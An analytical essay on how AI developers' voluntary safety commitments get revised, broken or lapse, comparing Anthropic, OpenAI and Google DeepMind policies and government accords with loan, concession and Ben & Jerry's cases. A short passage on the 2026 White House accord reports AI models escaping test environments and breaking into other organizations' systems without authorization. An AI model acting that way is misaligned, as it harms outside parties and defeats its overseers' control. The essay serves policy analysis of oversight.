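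The timing strengthens the complaint. On February 10, 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold for AI research, but wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing it would have required Anthropic to make a detailed case about the risks of misalignment, not necessarily to pause, and the company published such a report anyway. Even so, it repealed the promise as its models approached the thresholds where the promise might begin to restrict the company.

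Anthropic could have made the change less disruptive by giving notice. Under its rules, a new version of its scaling policy can take effect on the day it is published, so employees and outsiders have no guaranteed time to object or make other plans. A six-month notice period would still let Anthropic revise the policy as it learns from experience, but would stop it from dropping a promise as soon as it becomes inconvenient.

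The fairest conclusion is that Anthropic followed its own published rules when it withdrew the promise, and that people who relied on it have good reason to feel misled. They also have good reason to treat the current policy as a description of what the company intends, since the company can revise the policy when its intentions change.

### The autumn measures

Anthropic announced in the autumn that it had done more on its own to slow down, although readers who took that lesson from February would have expected further loosening. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the October prospectus that the company would accept embedded evaluators but do nothing else to slow down unless the whole industry joined in.

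Amodei's essay of November 30 disclosed the delay in training and the 14-day waiting period. It also disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A pause on general release protects the public from misuse of the newest models, but it does much less about the risks from models that Anthropic uses internally to speed up its own research. The waiting period is meant to address those risks.

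The measures differ in how easily Anthropic could withdraw them:

| Measure | What Anthropic has undertaken | How it could end |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Continuing access like that of employees | Anthropic could withdraw access, but the evaluators would know |
| Training delay | One delay of at least six weeks | It ends when training begins, unless Anthropic extends it |
| Waiting period | An experimental 14 days before a frontier model helps improve later ones | Anthropic can end the experiment |
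| Release pause | No general release of new advanced models for now | Anthropic decides when its safeguards have caught up |

None of these measures binds the company as a contract would. Amodei calls them voluntary first steps "which we hope to formalize over time". He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible, but he doesn't specify a test for this, who would decide, or who would verify it. Anthropic updated its policy page on December 2, two days after the essay, but the page still listed version 3.4, from July, as the current policy. So the company could reverse these measures without the board approval that a policy change requires.

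Embedded evaluators are the hardest to drop quietly, because a group of outsiders would notice immediately and could tell others. Anthropic cannot take back the weeks it has already waited during the training delay, but the delay does not oblige it to wait next time.

Lotz (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the announcement came less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock-market debut. The offering had been under way since June, when Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially filed a draft prospectus. The company may have waited until it had investors' money before telling them it would slow down, or the money may have allowed it to afford more caution. The embedded evaluators count against the more cynical explanation, because Anthropic committed to them in September, while it still had shares to sell.

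Anthropic's finances suggest it may have reason to hurry. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company lost $567 million from operations in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. The amended prospectus put its computing commitments at $895.4 billion. In Mowshowitz's reading, the original prospectus makes AI that improves AI the core of the business plan and warns that Anthropic would lose to its rivals without it. A waiting period slows that process, though 14 days does not slow it much.

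Partners could lose from a slowdown too. According to *Anthropic's S-1*, by the private-share marketplace Augment, Amazon has committed up to $33 billion to Anthropic, some of it dependent on milestones. If those milestones involve growth or new models, a slowdown could delay some of the money. Anthropic slowed down anyway, and it had enough cash to absorb the cost. This fits the dependence view, in which a developer with money keeps its safeguards. It fits the learning view at least as well, because Anthropic had announced 20 days earlier that it had crossed its most important threshold.

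### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, first published in December 2023, covers similar dangers under different names. Under the April 2025 version, a model with "high" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with "critical" capability needs them during development as well. OpenAI is supposed to halt further development of critical models until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on the advice of an internal safety group, and a board committee oversees the process.

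The same revision removed persuasion from the list of dangers that could block a release. OpenAI planned to deal with political manipulation through its usage rules instead. The revision also added a clause that lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk landscape has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

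On paper, this clause is tighter than Anthropic's version 3.0 in one respect, because OpenAI's requirements stay in force until a rival releases something dangerous, while Anthropic removed its requirement in advance. But the clause depends heavily on OpenAI's own judgment. Suppose one rival has released a model that can help a novice make a weapon. OpenAI can argue that a second such model adds little danger, because anyone who wants help already has it. If a third developer makes the same argument, each release looks harmless even though every new model gives attackers another system to break into.

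Google DeepMind published its *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024 and a second version in February 2025. The framework defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without better protection, and recommends a level of security for each. In the second version, DeepMind presented these security levels as recommendations for the whole field and wrote that its own adoption might depend on whether other developers adopted similar measures. The third version, published in September 2025, added a capability level for harmful manipulation, a risk similar to the one OpenAI had just dropped. It also extended safety reviews to the large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research.

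All three developers now make some of their safeguards depend on what rivals do:

| Developer | When it made safeguards depend on rivals | Position at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | Part of a company with about $100 billion in annual profit |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Heavily dependent on Microsoft, with SoftBank arriving |
| Anthropic | Narrow exception from 2023, wider in 2024, central to the policy from 2026 | Several investors and cloud suppliers |

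Three companies with very different funding arrived at similar terms within about 18 months. If dependence on one partner were the main cause, OpenAI should have moved well ahead of the others. Competition explains the pattern better, because all three face the same rivals. The companies may also have copied one another or drawn on METR's early suggestion of an escape clause, so the three cases may not be fully independent.

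### What the dates can show

Policy revisions often fall close to funding rounds and model launches, but the timing alone doesn't establish a connection. The table gives the gaps for the first five versions of Anthropic's policy.

| Version | Funding nearby | Launch nearby |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 19, 2023 | Amazon announced up to $4 billion 6 days later | None close |
| 2.0, October 15, 2024 | Amazon announced $4 billion more 38 days later | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 7 days later |
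| 2.1, March 31, 2025 | $3.5 billion round, 28 days earlier | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 35 days earlier |
| 2.2, May 14, 2025 | None close | Claude Opus 4, 8 days later |
| 3.0, February 24, 2026 | $30 billion round, 12 days earlier | Claude Opus 4.6, 19 days earlier |

Four of the five versions came within two weeks of a funding announcement or a launch, but this could easily be a coincidence because Anthropic raises money and launches models often. Suppose it has 10 such events a year, scattered at random. The chance that at least one falls within two weeks of any given date is 1 − e^(−10 × 28/365), or about 54 percent. At that rate, four or more of the five versions would match by chance about one time in four. With more events a year, chance matches would be even more likely.

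The timing of a revision can be misleading. Version 3.0 came out on the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, but Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for a year, and the revision left in place the limits on military use that Hegseth wanted removed. Version 3.3 came out six days before Anthropic filed its draft prospectus, but it mainly changed a threshold for biological and chemical weapons, which few investors would have noticed.

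The other two developers' dates are no more informative. OpenAI published its April 2025 revision one day before launching its o3 model and 15 days after announcing a $40 billion round led by SoftBank. Google DeepMind has no funding rounds, yet the second version of its policy came out in the same week that Google made Gemini 2.0 widely available. A working policy would also be revised near some launches, because staff find out which rules are unclear or out of date when they prepare to launch a more capable model.

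The timing of a revision is stronger evidence when the revision changes the rule that the event was about to trigger. Version 2.2 meets this test because it narrowed a security standard eight days before Anthropic first had to meet that standard. Version 3.0 partly meets it because the company repealed its promise to pause just as its models were approaching the thresholds. Neither change gave a funder or cloud provider anything it is known to have asked for. Both fit a simpler explanation, that a company rewrites a promise when it becomes hard to keep.

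## Voluntary promises to governments and the public

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind can rewrite their scaling policies without outside approval. They have also made safety promises directly to governments and the public, which gives outsiders more reason to complain when a company weakens one. But these promises carry no penalties, so a company that wants to break one has to consider only what else it might lose.

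### Who depends on whom

Suppose the baker promises the city, instead of her landlord, that she will close at 8 p.m. She and the city can't easily leave each other, because she can't take her oven with her and the city wants her bread and taxes. The neighbors are in a weaker position, since they can buy bread elsewhere but will still hear the noise. Instead of relying on her promise, the city could pass a law on closing times.

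The US government and American AI developers depend on each other in much the same way. The government wants their models for the economy and the military. It can choose among a handful of developers but can't replace them all. The developers want government contracts, permits for data centers and light regulation.

The threat of a law can be enough to make a developer keep a promise. Suppose the promise costs the developer 10 and a law would cost it 50. If breaking the promise would make the law 40 percentage points more likely, the developer avoids an expected loss of 20 by keeping it. If the government would notice a breach only half the time, the expected loss falls to 10 and the developer breaks even. Suppose voters then elect a government that dislikes regulation, and a breach it notices would make the law only 5 points more likely. If it still notices half of breaches, the expected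 loss is 1.25, and the developer will keep the promise only if it has some other reason to.

This calculation does not depend on how many funders a developer has. If voluntary promises fail mainly because the threat of a law is weak, they should fail at rich and poor developers alike.

### Three texts in three years

The Biden White House secured eight commitments from seven companies in July 2023. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the companies agreed to share information about dangers, guard their model weights, reward outsiders who reported flaws, and have both staff and outsiders attack their models to find weaknesses (red-teaming). They also agreed to help people identify AI-made audio and images, publish what their models could and couldn't do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such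 as cancer and climate change. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024.

The first round of commitments, in July, covered only models more powerful than the industry's current frontier. For the second round, in September, the White House changed this to models more powerful than the company's own best. Suppose the industry's best model scores 100 on some test and a company's best scores 60. If the company builds a model that scores 80, only the September wording covers it. The change made the commitments stricter for every developer except the leading one.

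The British and South Korean governments obtained the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from 16 companies at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

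President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general.) The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of controls:

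1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. These cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
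4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The first layer was partly a response to recent accidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organizations' systems without authorization, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents. Top developers already had controls of this kind, but they had sometimes failed (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). The second layer addresses another weakness. The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (cited in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

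The table compares the three texts.

| Feature | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model more powerful than the frontier, later than the company's own best | A model reaches a risk threshold that the company has set | The company trains or deploys a frontier model |
| Obligation | Eight broad tasks, including public reporting | Publish a framework; stop if risks stay above the thresholds | Four layers of controls and audits |
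| Decider | The company | The company, with some input from governments and others | The company, under a board committee |
| Verifier | Outside red-teamers for models, nobody for the company's controls | None required | An outside auditor that the company hires |
| Penalty | None | None | None |

The accord is stronger on verification than either earlier text. The 2023 commitments called for outsiders to red-team models, but not to audit a company's controls. Under the accord, an auditor might find out if those controls stop working. But if the auditor finds that a model can help a novice make a weapon, the company should fix the problem, and none of the accord's four layers requires it to hold the model back until then. Under the Seoul text, the company should hold the model back if that capability exceeds its threshold.

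The four layers also leave out several of the 2023 promises, including those on protecting model weights, rewarding outsiders who find flaws, labeling AI-generated content and reporting to the public. Auditors report to the board, so the public may never learn what they found. Amazon and Microsoft signed both earlier texts but not the accord.

"Voluntary" meant something different in 2023 than it did at Seoul. The 2023 commitments were to last until regulations on the same issues came into force. At Seoul, each company agreed to write rules for itself, and many did, but they could also rewrite those rules. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's scaling policy lets the company continue without adequate safeguards in some situations. This is hard to reconcile with the promise Anthropic made at Seoul, but the Seoul text made nobody responsible for objecting.

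In 2026, the voluntary promise was closer to a substitute for regulation. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. According to the accord's text, laws may eventually make sense. Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility for safety.

Officials from the administration's AI task force have since met the six companies to follow up, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, with January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The 2023 commitments had no comparable schedule.

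The quality of the audits will depend on who does them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the question of who audits the auditors a "giant loophole". Her firm sells such assessments and would probably benefit from a rule requiring accreditation, but the worry is reasonable because a company can replace an auditor it finds too strict. OpenAI has begun to address this. According to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it started a pilot in November with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, under protocols that cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

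### How companies scored on the 2023 commitments

Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, taken word for word from the White House text, and gave a point for an indicator only if the company itself had published sufficient evidence by December 31, 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company and agreed on 76 percent of the 480 judgments. The whole team discussed the rest.

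The average score was 53 percent and the median 50 percent. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent, and the eight that joined two months later averaged 45 percent. Companies did worst on guarding their model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The average for that commitment is 17 percent in the paper's abstract but 22.9 percent in its results section. With 11 zeros and a top score of 66.7 percent, the average can't exceed 21 percent, so the lower figure must be closer.

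These scores are nearly two years old, and they measure what companies disclosed more than what they did. A company that guarded its weights well but kept the details secret got no credit for it. The scores can also overstate a company's performance. Fourteen companies got full marks for labeling AI-made audio and images, although only eight of the 16 made models that produce them. Every company got the point for reporting its models' capabilities, which companies do anyway when they advertise.

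MIT Technology Review did an earlier, less formal review on the first anniversary of the commitments. It asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the review found progress on red-teaming and watermarking but less on information sharing and reporting.

The scores give some indication of whether dependence on a partner makes a company worse at keeping public promises.

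| Company | Score | Funding at the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% | Relied heavily on Microsoft |
| Anthropic | 80.0% | Backed by Amazon and Google |
| Google | 76.7% | Paid its own way |
| Microsoft | 73.3% | Paid its own way |
| Amazon | 66.7% | Paid its own way |
| Meta | 66.7% | Paid its own way |
| Apple | 13.3% | Paid its own way |

OpenAI scored higher than Apple, the opposite of what we would expect if dependence were the main problem. Apple had only five months to comply, which may explain its score, but Amazon and Meta had as long as OpenAI. The more likely explanation is that companies whose main business is AI publish more about it. The table is therefore weak evidence against a simple version of the dependence view, since a developer can publish a report on a model without hurting its partner.

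Even OpenAI missed five of the 30 points, including one for empowering its trust and safety teams. That point required evidence that a company gave such a team adequate resources or authority, and only Google and Inflection earned it.

### The 20 percent pledge

OpenAI had made a much more specific promise about resources in the same month as the White House commitments. On July 5, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team, led by Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had "secured to date" to the problem over four years, and hoped to solve it in that time.

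The team lasted ten months. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people familiar with the team's work, who said it never received anything close to the promised amount. It got a much smaller share of the company's quarterly computing budget, and OpenAI's leaders routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. In May 2024, Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 and moved the remaining members to other work. Leike wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

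The pledge sounded precise, but one of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. The source described three possible readings:

| Reading | Share of July 2023 compute due in the first year |
|---|---|
| 20 percent in each of the four years | 20 percent |
| 5 percent in each of the four years | 5 percent |
| Little at first, and most of it in the fourth year | 1 or 2 percent |

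Tech Brew, summarizing a New Yorker investigation, reports that the team got around 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware. If that is a share of the same total, OpenAI was on schedule only under the last reading, which would have left 14 to 17 percent to be provided in the year ending in July 2027, three years after the team was disbanded.

In the summer of 2024, five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honor the pledge. Their letter, published by Senator Schatz's office, asked what steps it would take to do so or, if it would not, what percentage it was actually devoting to safety. According to BNN Bloomberg (2024), OpenAI replied that it would keep the promise over multiple years. But it also said it had always meant the promise to cover safety work across the company. Altman described the pledge the same way in a post quoted by NDTV.

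The original announcement only partly supports that account. OpenAI wrote that it expected "many teams to contribute", so the new team had no exclusive claim to the computing power. But the pledge was for aligning superintelligence, and OpenAI described the new team's work as "in addition to existing work" on the safety of products such as ChatGPT. If OpenAI now counts all safety work, it can meet the target partly with computing power for work it originally treated as separate.

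The promise also became easier to meet every year because OpenAI tied it to a fixed amount of computing power. If the company's computing power tripled annually, the 20 percent it pledged in 2023 would have been less than 1 percent of what it had by July 2026. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports a figure that readers could easily confuse with the pledge, but it measures the extra computing OpenAI needs to monitor its models. That monitoring is a real expense, but it doesn't pay for the research OpenAI promised.

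The decisions Kahn's sources describe were OpenAI's own, and nothing published suggests that Microsoft asked it to give the team too little computing power. But Microsoft was then OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier, and ChatGPT and research both needed scarce chips, so dependence may have contributed by making every chip more valuable. Most of the sources said the problem worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and lost his influence inside the company, though one said it had been there from the start.

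### A public promise and a private veto

An earlier public promise, in OpenAI's charter, is better evidence for the dependence view. OpenAI promised that if a careful, like-minded rival came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that rival and help it instead. Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, wanted the 2019 deal with Microsoft to protect this "merge and assist" clause. His notes describe this as his top safety demand, according to Tech Brew's summary of the New Yorker report. As the deal closed, he found that Microsoft had received a veto over any such merger.

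If this account is right, OpenAI left its charter unchanged but gave Microsoft, its first large funder, the power to stop it from keeping a promise it had made to the public. Microsoft had little reason to help a rival of the company it had invested in. The account is secondhand and comes from someone who left to found a competitor, but it is consistent with the approval rights over major decisions that Microsoft is known to have acquired in the same deal.

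### Rewritten, broken and lapsed promises

Promises to the public can fail in ways that call for different evidence.

| What happened | Example | How to recognize it |
|---|---|---|
| The company rewrote it | Anthropic's promise to pause | Two published versions differ |
| The company did not keep it | OpenAI's 20 percent pledge | The words stay the same but the conduct falls short |
| It lapsed with a change of government | The 2023 White House commitments | Nobody in office asks about it |

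Rewriting a promise is the easiest kind of erosion to detect, because anyone can compare the versions. Outsiders usually need leaks or a whistleblower to show that a company didn't keep its word, as they did with OpenAI's 20 percent pledge. After the team was gone, OpenAI described that pledge more broadly, which came close to rewriting it.

The 2023 commitments lapsed in practice but not formally. Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI when he returned to office in January 2025, but Wang and colleagues point out that nobody undid the companies' promises. Those promises were provisional, and state and European laws now cover some of the same issues, so a company could argue that parts of its promise have expired. Few people would notice, because even the Biden administration never created a way to monitor the commitments.

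A lapse like this is weak evidence about whether partners erode protective terms, because it could happen without a funder or supplier asking for anything. It fits the simple calculation about the threat of a law, in which a developer can lose its reason to comply after an election.

### Leverage in both directions

A government can also strengthen promises through what it buys and licenses. It could refuse to buy models from a developer that hasn't passed an outside audit, which would be close to a penalty. The audit requirement would bind a developer for as long as it wanted the contract. A licensing rule could also cover developers that sell nothing to the government.

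The same power can weaken promises. In February 2026, the Pentagon used its position as a customer to demand that Anthropic drop its limits on military use, and punished the company when it refused. Seven months later, the same administration asked Anthropic and five other companies for more audits and board oversight. These requests are consistent because Anthropic's limits restricted something the government wanted to do, while the accord did not.

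Governments are supposed to represent the people a safety promise protects, but a government that buys the product is also a partner with its own interests. More leverage over developers therefore helps the public only where the government's interests match the public's. The best check is for outsiders to see what the government asks for. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked Trump to publish a voluntary framework, based on his executive order of June 2, under which federal officials review frontier models and get priority access to them. The groups objected that the process was confidential. While it stays confidential, the public can't tell how much the reviews make models safer and how much they just give agencies an early look.

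## How terms fare in loans, concessions and company takeovers

The AI cases come from a few companies, and they overrepresent broken promises because keeping a promise doesn't make news. Lawsuits add to this bias, since people rarely sue over kept promises, and much of what we know about OpenAI's contracts came out because Musk sued.

This selection problem can badly distort estimates of how often promises erode. Suppose developers make 100 promises and weaken 20. If the press covers 90 percent of the weakened promises and 10 percent of the kept ones, readers will hear about 18 weakened and 8 kept. They will conclude that about 70 percent of promises erode, when the true figure is 20 percent.

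It also makes causes hard to identify. If 80 percent of developers rely on one partner, about 80 percent of weakened terms will come from such developers even if dependence makes no difference. To learn whether dependence matters, we need to compare how often terms survive at dependent and independent developers. Studies of loans and public concessions come closer to this because they start from a large set of contracts and count both those that changed and those that didn't.

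### Loans that almost always change

Roberts and Sufi (2009), in *Renegotiation of financial contracts*, followed a random sample of 1,000 loan agreements that US public companies signed with lenders from 1996 to 2005. They searched each borrower's later filings for the first change to the loan's size, interest rate or length that the original contract had not provided for. Borrowers and lenders renegotiated 645 of the loans. Another 208 reached maturity without such a change, and the outcome of the other 147 is unknown, often because another company had bought the borrower.

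Over 90 percent of loans with a stated length of more than a year changed before maturity. The first change came after about 18 months on average, and the changes were large. When the parties changed the size of a loan, for example, the average change was $193 million, in a sample where the average loan was $450 million.

Few of these borrowers were in trouble. Fewer than 18 percent of the renegotiations had any link to a missed payment or a broken *covenant*, which is a borrower's promise to stay within limits such as a maximum ratio of debt to cash flow. Most followed new information about the borrower's finances or changes in the wider economy. The results often suited the borrower:

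| Result of the first renegotiation | Share |
|---|---|
| Clearly better for the borrower (more credit at no higher rate, or a lower rate with no less credit) | 28% |
| More credit, at a higher or unknown rate | 34% |
| Less credit, at a lower or unknown rate, including early repayment | 18% |
| Clearly worse for the borrower | 15% |
| Only the length changed | 5% |

Borrowers with other ways to raise money were more likely to get better terms. Most of the loans had no penalty for early repayment, so a borrower with another willing lender could credibly threaten to leave. Roberts and Sufi used a rising share price as one sign of such alternatives, because it makes selling stock a cheaper way to raise money. In an average quarter, 2.4 percent of loans changed clearly in the borrower's favor. The chance of such a change was 1.2 percentage points higher for borrowers whose shares had done well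 than for those whose shares had done badly, and 1.6 points lower when banks in general had become more indebted. Both differences are sizable relative to the 2.4 percent average, though a rising share price may also show that the borrower has become a safer customer.

Borrowers seldom had to carry out the threat, since only 11 percent of renegotiations brought in a new lead bank. Borrowers in difficulty had the weakest alternatives. Of the borrowers that accepted clearly worse terms, 21 percent had reported breaking a covenant in the previous year, compared with 5 percent of those that got clearly better terms.

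Roberts and Sufi left out renegotiations that changed only covenants. This matters here because covenants are the nearest thing in a loan to a protective term. Roberts, in *The Role of Dynamic Renegotiation and Asymmetric Information in Financial Contracting*, later found that the typical bank loan changes five times, or about every nine months, and that each round significantly modifies the covenants too. OpenAI and Microsoft revised their terms less often, making four major revisions between July 2019 and April 2026, or about one every 20 months.

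A change to a contract is weak evidence that anything went wrong. But a loan covenant protects the lender, who has to agree before it can be loosened and presumably gets something in return. The public had no veto over changes to the AGI clause.

### Concessions and the missing water customers

A concession gives a private company the right to run a public service, such as a water system, usually for 15 to 30 years. In return, the company accepts limits on its prices and often promises to invest. These terms benefit its customers, who, like the public in the AI cases, don't sign the contract.

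In *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions*, Guasch (2004) studied more than 1,000 concessions that governments in Latin America and the Caribbean granted between 1985 and 2000. He counted only renegotiations that significantly changed a contract in ways it had not provided for. By that measure, 30 percent of the contracts were renegotiated. Excluding telecommunications, where governments had mostly sold the companies outright, the share was 41.5 percent.

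| Sector | Share renegotiated | Average time to renegotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 10% | Not given separately |
| Transportation | 55% | 3.1 years |
| Water and sanitation | 74% | 1.6 years |
| All sectors | 30% | 2.2 years |

Guasch attributes much of the difference between sectors to outside options. If an electricity or telephone company threatens to leave, the government can often turn to another. It can't easily replace the company running a city's only water network, and households can't buy tap water from anyone else. Water differs from electricity in other ways, including its politics, but the pattern is what bargaining theory would predict.

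The operating companies asked for 61 percent of the renegotiations, governments asked for 26 percent, and the two asked jointly for the rest. The operators also gained more often:

| Term | Changed in the operator's favor | Changed against the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Investment deadlines | 69% delayed | 18% brought forward |
| Prices | 62% raised | 19% lowered |
| Annual fee to the government | 31% | 17% |
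| Value of assets counted in setting returns | 46% | 22% |

Governments can exploit operators too, because a company can't take its pipes with it if it leaves. Some governments reopened contracts for political reasons, often around elections. Still, Guasch concludes that customers lost on average.

The operator in these cases was the committed party, and it usually escaped its promises because the government had no other operator to turn to. In the dependence view of AI, the committed party is instead the weaker one, a developer that gives up its promise to a strong partner. Concessions more closely resemble the promises developers make to governments. If an agency relies on a single developer's models, that developer may be able to loosen its safety promises the way a water company raises its prices.

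Outside telecommunications, 46 percent of the concessions that governments awarded by competitive bidding later changed, compared with 8 percent of those they negotiated with a single company. Guasch argues that a company negotiating alone gets generous terms from the start and has little reason to reopen them. Bidders who expect to renegotiate can promise more than they intend to deliver, so an auction may select the company that is best at renegotiating rather than the one that is best at running a water system.

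Judging AI developers by how often they revise their policies can be misleading, because a developer that promised very little in 2023 would have had little to weaken since.

Governments and operators renegotiated 17 percent of concessions where a regulator existed and 61 percent where none did. This simple comparison may overstate the effect of regulators, because governments that set them up probably also wrote better contracts.

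### Good for both signatories

The loan and concession studies both suggest that the less dependent party tends to do better when a contract changes, but they agree much less on whether the changes are benign.

Changing a loan's terms can leave both sides better off, for example when the existing contract would stop a healthy company from making a good investment. *Long-run Performance of Debt Renegotiations* compares borrowers that renegotiated with similar companies that did not. The renegotiating borrowers' stock returns were 13 percent higher over the next three years and 20 percent higher over five, and the effect was strongest for waivers and for changes to interest rates and covenants. Lenders may have been more willing to accommodate companies they already expected to do well, which would explain part of the gap.

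Concessions can need changing for equally good reasons. The World Bank expects contracts lasting decades to need changes from time to time, and recommends that someone outside the agency that signed the contract review any large additional investment. But a change can benefit both the operator and the government at customers' expense, for example if a price rise pays for a higher fee to the treasury.

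AI contracts resemble loans because circumstances change quickly, and concessions because some of the people affected are not part of the negotiations. We should therefore expect frequent revisions, many of them sensible, and worry most about terms that benefit people who have no say in them. OpenAI and Microsoft can settle their revenue split between themselves, but a limit on who may use AGI also concerns people outside the two companies.

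### Ben & Jerry's after the sale

Company takeovers can show what happens to a mission over a longer period. In April 2000, Ben & Jerry's (2000) announced that Unilever would buy the ice cream maker for $326 million and let it operate separately. The founders, Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield, said they would have preferred to stay independent, but they obtained unusual protections. Food Online (2000) reported that, besides the independent board's power over the social mission, two directors could sue Unilever at Unilever's expense if it broke the agreement. Cohen (2022) later submitted the contract to a court in *Ben and Jerrys v. Conopco Declaration of Ben Cohen With Exhibits*. It also has sections on the company's charitable foundation and on "social milestones".

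Serious conflict began in 2021, when Ben & Jerry's board decided to end sales in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. The next year, Ben & Jerry's sued to stop Unilever from selling the local rights to its Israeli licensee, arguing that the deal violated the 2000 agreement. Ben & Jerry's also said the deal conflicted with its "core values" (Fortune, 2022). The two sides settled that year. In 2024, the board sued again, accusing Unilever of blocking its statements on Gaza. It later added claims that Unilever had suppressed criticism of President Trump and removed a chief executive who supported the company's activism. Unilever denies censoring the company and says the chief executive resigned voluntarily.

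Unilever separated its ice cream business in December 2025 as The Magnum Ice Cream Company, keeping a 19.9 percent stake, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*. New nine-year term limits, applied retroactively, then forced out three Ben & Jerry’s directors, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported that by late January six of the eight directors had gone, and the two who remained had links to the parent company or Unilever. Magnum says that the directors had become ineligible and that it acted within its contractual rights, according to ConfectioneryNews' *Inside Magnum and Ben & Jerry’s legal battle* (2026).

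In August 2026, a federal judge dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026), the agreement's "plain meaning" gave neither the foundation nor the Class I directors a right to sue on the company's behalf. The directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules and pursue payments that they say Unilever owes under the 2022 settlement. The ruling may not settle what the two directors described in 2000 could have done, but a right to sue is little use if the people who want to sue turn out not to have it.

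| Protection | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Independent board | Company named three new directors in August; Cohen says it added them improperly |
| Right to enforce the agreement | Most claims dismissed, the rest continuing |
| Foundation | Plans to suspend work on December 31 |

The Ben & Jerry's Foundation blames the suspension of its operations on an April 2025 decision to cut off its funding (Vermont Business Magazine, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation suspends operations after funding cutoff by Unilever/Magnum*, 2026). Magnum told Harvey that it was "firmly committed" to providing money (*Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*, 2026). By late August, Ben & Jerry's planned to replace the foundation (Wells-Spackman, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, 2026).

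Some of the mission has survived. Mirza (2026) reports in *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission* that the new directors have backgrounds in fields such as civil rights and environmental justice. The chief executive, Jochanan Senf, told Brady (2026), in *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner*, that the company was still working on causes such as support for refugees in Britain. Its sales grew by more than 9 percent in the third quarter, so customers don't seem to be punishing Magnum for the dispute.

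Ben & Jerry's gave up its outside option when it sold itself, and its founders were still trying to separate the brand from Magnum in October, according to Neerman (2026), in *Long summer boosts sales at Magnum*. This supports the view that dependence erodes commitments, but dependence can't explain the timing. Unilever had owned the company for 21 years before a decision that had become costly for Unilever caused the relationship to start breaking down.

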